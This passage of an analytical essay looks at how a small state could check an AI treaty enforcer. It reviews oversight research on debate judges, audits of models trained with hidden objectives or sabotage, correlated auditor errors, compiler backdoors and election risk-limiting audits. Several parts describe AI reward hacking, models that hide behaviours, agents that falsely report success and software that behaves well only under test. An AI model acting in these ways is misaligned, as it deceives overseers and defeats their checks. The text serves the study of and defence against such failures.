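1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in the game would win about one time in 11. But a model's rating in a game can differ from its general ability, and some games favour the overseer. Engels and colleagues therefore measured how skill in four games rises with general ability. In one game, the overseer looked for backdoors that another model had hidden in programs. In another, it played a monitor trying to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping. The third was a debate judged by the overseer, and the fourth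 was Mafia, a party game in which villagers look for a hidden killer.

The researchers then estimated the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points stronger in general ability than the overseer. The overseer could use intermediate systems, so that a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of three steps works 80 percent of the time, all three work only 51 percent of the time. Even with the best number of steps, the estimates were 9.4 percent for the escape game, 10.0 percent for backdoors, 13.5 percent for Mafia and 51.7 percent for debate. The debate figure is close to the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin. All four figures fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

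These percentages come from fitted lines and simplified games, so they are not the odds for a real audit. In the backdoor game, for instance, stronger models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot. The general pattern, that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, is more credible than any of the numbers.

An enforcer's auditor doesn't have to be the weaker system, though. The enforcer has one narrow job, and the member states could agree never to give it a model more capable than the best ones available to auditors. The officials who have to judge the auditor's findings would then be the weakest party.

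### Debate with human and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people in roughly that position. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief. After reading a short debate between two copies of an AI model, participants chose the right statement 57.6 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent, but were still wrong more than two times in five. A single adviser made no significant difference.

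Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that might be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. If the small state could only run a small model on its own computers, using it to judge debates could be worse than having no debate.

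A debater can also win people over without better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved judgements towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever suspect was guilty. The typical trick may be less effective, because the study included only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But training an AI system to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

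In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. Adding a critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. In early experiments, however, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words.

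Elasky and colleagues paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic made the judge significantly more accurate in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, which tended to summarise the objections rather than check them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so the small state could ask for just one independent critique of the authority's explanation and spend the money it saves on checking the critic's objections.

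AI advisers can also work through their disagreements together instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that the weakest judges did 6.3 percent better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. Officials with no technical training might well prefer an agreed answer to an argument, but they would have no warning if both advisers had made the same mistake.

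### Audits with planted faults

The most direct way to test an auditor is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, and asked four teams of researchers to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal numbers and search its training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. Most outside assessors of AI companies have access closer to the fourth team's.

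Anthropic then gave the same model to an AI agent, which found the objective in 13 percent of its runs. The agent often settled on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When many copies of the agent worked in parallel and another program pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on other models.

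Testing an auditor on a single model can't show how it performs on other faults. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it. Their AI investigator, which ran on a fairly small model, identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs by chatting with the target, and in 58.0 percent with the best extra tool. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault, averaging 51.3 percent across tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest.

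| Test | Auditor | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a hidden objective | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams found it | No clean model to accuse |
| The same model | AI agents | 13% of single runs, 42% when pooled | No clean model to accuse |
| Ten planted behaviours | AI agent, with a person reading its results | 7 of 10 | Many suspicious transcripts for the person to sort |
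| 56 models with hidden behaviours | AI agent | 35.5%, or 58.0% with the best tool | Up to nine wrong guesses allowed |
| Three saboteurs and two clean models | Person and AI agent | 3 of 3 | None |
| The same five models | AI agent alone | 1 of 3 | Neither clean model stood out |

The last column is the weakest part of this evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues let the investigator make ten guesses and counted a run as successful if any of them was right. The investigator was also told that every model had a planted behaviour. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but people would soon stop listening to a real auditor that made nine false accusations for every true one.

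Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work when faults are rare. Suppose that ten entries in a log of 10,000 are bad, and that an AI auditor flags 90 percent of the bad entries and 5 percent of the good ones. It will flag nine bad entries and about 500 good ones. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each, finding the nine mistakes will take more than 250 hours. That is far less time than reading the whole log would take, but the small state still needs an engineer to do the work.

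Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include clean models. They trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two clean versions. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results. He identified all five correctly. But two clean models are too few to give a good estimate of the false alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly accused half of all clean models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time.

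The AI agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of notes into a summary. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The small state's officials could similarly ask for the 50 most suspicious entries along with the summary, and have someone read those entries.

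AI auditors may also accept a record's claims about itself. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines AI agents that report finishing a task when they haven't, and finds that AI judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof of success. An AI auditor might likewise accept an enforcer's entry that ended with "breach confirmed after full review", unless it compared the entry with the data centre's own records.

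The newest result looks much better, though it comes from a selected set of models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a new auditing method on seven models from AuditBench, and it worked on all of them. The researchers had started with 13 models but dropped six that didn't show their hidden behaviour often or distinctly enough. That is a sensible way to find out whether a method can work at all, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on a fault that appears only rarely.

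All these tests share a further limit, which is that AI models may behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

### Mistakes that auditors share

If AI auditors make independent mistakes, using several of them quickly raises the chance of catching a fault that one would often miss, as the earlier arithmetic about specialists reading a log shows. But AI models may well overlook the same things, because they learn from much of the same text and a few companies build the best ones.

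*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examines how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If a question has one right answer and three wrong ones, two models that pick among the wrong answers at random will agree a third of the time, so more agreement than that suggests a common cause. The study (2025) found that models' errors were correlated, and more so among accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. Part of this pattern could have a harmless explanation, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth and any good model may be more likely to choose them.

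*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The Hugging Face investigators may have run into the first problem, because their AI readers used one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The second finding means that more capable auditors could each miss less, but be more likely to miss the same things.

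A majority vote among AI judges doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share. If three judges were each right 89 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 97 percent of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small AI models as judges, and its best three-model jury reached 89.61 percent, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues likewise found no significant gain from increasing their AI panels from three judges to seven.

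AI auditors can also all miss the same fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five models from three developers look for errors in a set of biology questions. All five missed that the term "frequency ratio" in one question was ambiguous, even when they also had summaries of how AI agents had tried to answer it. This is worrying because an ambiguous term in the enforcer's specification could cause a wrongful shutdown.

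A common blind spot is a fault that several auditors all miss for the same reason. Let *c* be the probability that a fault lies in a blind spot that all the auditors share. If it doesn't, suppose that each auditor misses it with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that all *k* auditors miss it is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᵏ.

The table uses *q* = 0.2, so each auditor catches four out of five faults outside the blind spot.

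| Number of auditors | All miss it, no shared blind spot | All miss it, *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

With five auditors, a shared blind spot that covers one fault in 20 makes a miss more than 150 times as likely. The first few auditors are still worth having, but going from three to ten reduces the chance of a miss by less than one percentage point. Making the auditors more different from one another helps more. Two auditors with a shared blind spot of 1 percent miss a fault 4.96 percent of the time, slightly less often than ten auditors with a shared blind spot of 5 percent.

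The member states could estimate *c* by planting faults and counting those that every auditor misses, but they would need to plant many. If *c* is 0.05, there is a 36 percent chance that none of 20 planted faults lies in the blind spot, and it takes about 60 to reduce that chance to 5 percent. The member states could also plant only faults they had thought of. For example, they wouldn't test whether the auditors noticed an ambiguity in the treaty's definition of a training run unless someone had already realised it was there.

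To make *c* smaller, the states could hire auditors who use different methods and models from different developers, and have a person examine some of the evidence directly. They should also collect each auditor's report before the auditors see one another's. When Carro and colleagues let copies of one model discuss a question, correct judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often than incorrect ones did. In panels of different models, the incorrect judges switched more often, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 percent.

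Finding different models may be difficult because only a few companies build the most capable ones, and the enforcer polices those companies' training runs. The small state might have to choose between a strong auditor from a developer with an interest in the result and a weaker one from somebody else.

### Checking one untrusted tool with another

Software engineers faced a similar regress with compilers. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide a backdoor that no reader of source code could find. He altered a compiler so that it did two things:

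1. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a backdoor.
2. When it compiled a new version of the compiler, it added both of these alterations to that version.

He could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code. The source would look clean, but every compiler built from it with the altered compiler would still contain them. As with XZ, a reproducible build wouldn't reveal the problem.

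David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling and published it in 2005. Suppose you suspect compiler *A*, and you have its source code and a second compiler, *T*, that other people wrote independently.

1. Compile *A*'s source code with *T*. The result contains different machine instructions from *A*, because *T* translates differently, but it should behave as *A*'s source code describes.
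2. Use that result to compile *A*'s source code again. The output should now be identical to *A*, bit for bit.

If the output differs from *A*, something is wrong, and it may be Thompson's trick. *T* doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it doesn't contain a matching trick. Wheeler thus ended the regress by using a second compiler that was unlikely to be corrupt in the same way, without having to find one that everybody trusts.

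The small state could copy this by giving the same log to two AI auditors from rival developers. The method would work fairly well for questions with exact answers. If the state asked both auditors to list every shutdown that lacked an officer's signature, the lists should match, and an official could look up any entry that appeared on only one.

Comparing auditors' answers works much less well for questions of judgement, such as whether the evidence justified shutting down the weather model. Wheeler could rely on an exact match because a compiler follows fixed rules, so two honest routes lead to the same string of bits. Two honest auditors can weigh the same evidence differently, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had a fault. Their agreement would also be weaker evidence than a match between compilers, because two AI models that learned from the same text may easily make the same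 mistake, whereas separate groups of programmers are unlikely to invent the same backdoor.

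## Can some checks be made simple enough for non-experts?

Two AI auditors that agree about a shutdown may both be wrong, and the small state's officials can't tell. The officials would be better off if they could check a few things themselves, without needing anyone to interpret the results. A German court has ruled that citizens are entitled to checks of this kind in elections, and election researchers have designed some that work.

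### Must citizens be able to check for themselves?

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people in five states voted on machines that stored the votes only electronically. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* found their use unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. Neither voters nor polling station officials could see whether the machines had recorded a vote correctly.

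A federal technical institute had tested sample machines and the interior ministry had approved them, but the court held that official testing can't replace a check by the citizen. It also thought that publishing the test reports or source code would add little, because only specialists can evaluate them and they concern a stage long before the vote. An authority that published its enforcer's code and a formal proof would also fall short of this standard, because only specialists could evaluate them.

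One of the court's arguments applies well to an enforcer. A single software fault can affect every machine that runs the program, whereas large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and is likely to be discovered. A faulty update to the enforcer could likewise shut down innocent sites in many countries at once. The rest of the reasoning is harder to apply because the court based its rule on the special role of elections, in which the people hand power to a parliament, and accepted exceptions even there, such as postal voting.

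The judgment still allowed voting machines that also produce a paper record for voters to check and officials to keep for a recount. It let the 2005 result stand because nothing suggested that the machines had gone wrong. But according to NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, nobody moved to adopt machines that met the requirement, and the ruling effectively ended electronic voting in the country.

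The philosopher Seth Lazar asks for something less demanding. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that people who use AI to govern owe the governed an explanation that lets a reasonably competent citizen find out whether those in power follow proper procedures and have the right to hold that power. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents to be litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up some litter but can't show that anybody appointed them. He concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

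To apply his test, citizens need to know what rule the AI model applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, and who authorised the decision. They don't need to know how the model works. His example is Robodebt, an Australian system that relied on averaging people's income over time and sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. Once somebody explains the averaging rule, anyone can see how a person who worked in the summer and claimed benefits in the winter might be wrongly accused.

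Central banks and courts rely on experts, but both also give outsiders something simple to check. Central banks set interest rates with models that few voters could follow, and courts apply laws that few litigants have read. Most democracies accept this because a legislature sets the bank's goal and a higher court can overrule a lower one. Some people would conclude that accountable experts are enough, and this is a strong argument against making citizens check everything. Still, anyone can compare inflation with the bank's target, and the losing side in a lawsuit usually gets written reasons and a chance to appeal.

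Lazar considers a similar objection from medicine, that most patients would prefer a treatment that works for unknown reasons to an inferior one that doctors can explain. He thinks this preference is reasonable because trials measure how well the treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors want them to recover. An enforcer lacks much of this, since no trial can count the forbidden runs it missed in practice, and a powerful member state may want it to fail. Leaving everything to experts is therefore riskier in enforcement than in medicine.

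Lazar also accepts that some explanations should stay secret. An army shouldn't explain its use of AI to the enemy, but it should do so to elected representatives in a secure setting. The authority could disclose its threshold for action in the same restricted way. Most citizens would then depend on their representatives to check the threshold, so Lazar's position is closer to delegation than it first appears.

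### Checking the result instead of the software

The German court's preferred remedy, a paper record, reflects a more general principle. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, call a voting system software independent if an unnoticed software fault can't change the result without leaving a way to detect the change. In a later version of the paper with the same title, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest (2008) developed the idea and summed it up as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

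Rivest suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the software in a voting system. If the adversary could then change the winner with no risk of discovery, the system is software dependent. All-electronic machines fail this test, but a scanner that reads paper ballots passes because people can count the same ballots by hand. Nobody has to prove that the scanner's software is correct, which he considers practically impossible for complex programs.

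Rivest calls a system strongly software independent if officials can also correct the result without holding the election again. Paper ballots usually allow this, since a full hand count shows who won.

A check can be independent of the software and still be too difficult for most people. Most people already know how to read a paper ballot, but Rivest's definition also covers cryptographic systems, which let voters detect whether the computer has lost or changed their votes. *Intelligo ut Confido* (2024) reports a trial of one such system, Selene, with 300 participants, who gave it low ratings for usability and trust. Those who understood it better tended to trust it more. *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (2015) describes a survey of people in London who used a different system to vote in a state election in Victoria, Australia. The system gave them a receipt to check,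 and some thought the receipt showed how they had voted, which it is designed not to do.

### Why about 600 ballots are enough

Counting every ballot by hand would be slow and expensive, so a risk-limiting audit usually checks only a random sample. Its risk limit is the largest chance that, if the reported winner actually lost, the auditors will stop before a full hand count. *A gentle introduction to risk-limiting audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a version called ballot polling, which works roughly as follows for a risk limit of 5 percent.

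Suppose the machines report 55 percent of the vote for candidate A and 45 percent for B. The auditors set a score *T* to 1 and draw ballots at random.

1. If a ballot is for A, they multiply *T* by 2 × 0.55 = 1.1.
2. If it is for B, they multiply *T* by 2 × 0.45 = 0.9.
3. When *T* reaches 20, they confirm that A won. If it doesn't, they keep drawing, if necessary until they have counted every ballot.

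The target is 20 because the risk limit is one in 20. If the race was really a tie, each draw is equally likely to multiply *T* by 1.1 or by 0.9, so *T* stays the same on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 can reach $20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise the game would pay out more than $1 on average. If A actually lost, *T* is even less likely to reach 20.

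Now suppose that the reported result is right. A typical 100 ballots will include 55 for A and 45 for B, so *T* grows by a factor of

1.1⁵⁵ × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 1.65.

After 600 ballots it has grown by 1.65⁶ ≈ 20, and the auditors can stop. More generally, for a margin *m* and a risk limit *α*, the average number of ballots is about

2 ln(1/*α*) / *m*².

*ClipAudit* (2017) notes that the top of this fraction is about 6 with a 5 percent risk limit, so a 10 percent margin calls for about 6/0.1² = 600 ballots. The number of voters doesn't appear in the formula and matters far less than the margin, so a large country needs hardly more ballots than a large city with the same margin.

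| Margin | Average number of ballots, 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 15,000 |

These are averages, and with a 10-point margin about one audit in ten would need more than 1,200 ballots. But an audit can still require far fewer ballots than a full count. Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1 percent of the vote, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed this at a 10 percent risk limit by examining roughly 97 of the 13.7 million ballots.

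Colorado has routinely run some form of statewide risk-limiting audit since 2017, and IFES's *Risk Limiting Audits* (2024) considers how other countries could adopt them. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) propose a form of ballot polling that can start in polling places on election night. In principle, poll workers could do it with dice, a pencil and paper. The paper estimates that a sample of 1 percent of the ballots would have had at least a 99 percent chance of confirming the 2016 presidential result in 42 states, if the reported margins were right.

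An observer can watch someone draw a ballot, read it and do the multiplication. Few observers could prove that 20 is the right place to stop, so most still rely on mathematicians for that. But the proof is the same for every election, and mathematicians anywhere can check it without seeing secret material. Trusting them is much safer than trusting an expert whose only information came from the election authority.

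The audit depends entirely on the paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that it may be "mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody added, removed or altered ballots. The sample is also small because the audit checks only who won. Six hundred ballots could confirm A's victory even if the scanner had misread a few thousand others, but one wrongful shutdown matters a great deal to the small state.

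A comparison audit is closer to what that state needs. In the simplest form, auditors compare individual paper ballots with the machine's readings of them. With a 5-point margin and a 10 percent risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule lets them stop after 96 ballots if every one matches, whereas ballot polling would need more than 1,800 on average. Comparing two independent records of the same event is very informative, but it requires someone to keep both records.

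### A paper ballot for the enforcer

An enforcer has no ballots, so its designers would have to create records that don't depend on its software. The arrangement below is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

Each data centre could have a sealed meter from a supplier with no ties to the authority. The meter would record every power cut, and the enforcer couldn't alter the record. The authority would publish a list of its shutdowns, which an official could compare with the meter's record in an afternoon. The authority would have to explain any shutdown that appeared in the record but not on the list.

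The authority would also send the operator and its government a plain-language notice within a day, stating which rule the enforcer applied, what evidence it had, which officer approved the shutdown and how to appeal. Lazar thinks citizens need much the same facts. Suppose the notice states that the machines had drawn 40 megawatts without a break for nine days. If the electricity bills show several long pauses, the small state has found a mistake without reading any code.

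Appeals would go to an outside body that could order the authority to restore the power and pay compensation. A weather model produces forecasts, so the officials could show the judges nine days of them. The judges would still need an engineer to confirm that the forecasts had required all the machines, because an evader could run a small weather model as cover.

Some governments might not appeal, for fear of looking suspicious. A lottery could pick closed cases for a panel of ordinary people from the member states, so that the authority couldn't choose its best ones. The panel would hear both sides, as a jury does, and decide whether the evidence in the notice was true, whether it justified the shutdown, and whether the authority had treated similar sites alike. If four of the year's 40 shutdowns were wrongful and the panel heard ten cases, it would have a 70 percent chance of hearing at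 least one of the four.

The panel would have a harder job than people counting ballots. Lindeman and Stark say officials must settle the rules for reading ballots before an audit starts, but a treaty may leave "prohibited" vague. Member states could give the panel worked examples, though a new kind of training run might fit none of them.

Another difference is that auditors can finish checking an election before the winner takes office, whereas a shutdown takes effect at once. An appeal can restore the power, but it can't make up for a storm warning that never went out. In Rivest's terms, the records would make wrongful shutdowns detectable but only partly correctable. The states could require a warning period before each shutdown, but that would give a real evader time to copy its work and move it.

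### Failures that leave no evidence

None of these records would show that the enforcer had ignored a forbidden run. Checks like these rely on complaints, and nobody would have a reason to complain, so skilled inspectors would still have to visit sites at random. Rivest describes a similar gap in elections, where a hand count can't reveal that there are more ballots than voters if the list of people who voted exists only in a computer.

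The checks would also miss secret actions. If the enforcer passed a finding to a rival state, the small state's meter would not record it. Member states could reduce this risk by giving the enforcer very few ways to act, such as a single connection to the shutdown switches, and having inspectors look for any other ways it could act. But an official with access to the findings could still leak them.

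Past results are weak evidence about conditions that haven't arisen yet. Election officials repeat their audits because a correct count this year doesn't show that the software will count correctly next time. Test runs don't fully solve this problem because, as Rivest points out, a tester working for an attacker could signal to malicious voting software that it is in a test, so that it counts correctly until the real election. An enforcer might handle 40 ordinary shutdowns correctly and then fail during a war between two members, or when a new chip makes weather models look like training runs. No meter or notice could reveal that fault in advance, so the small state would still need specialists to look for it in the code, the specification and the test results.
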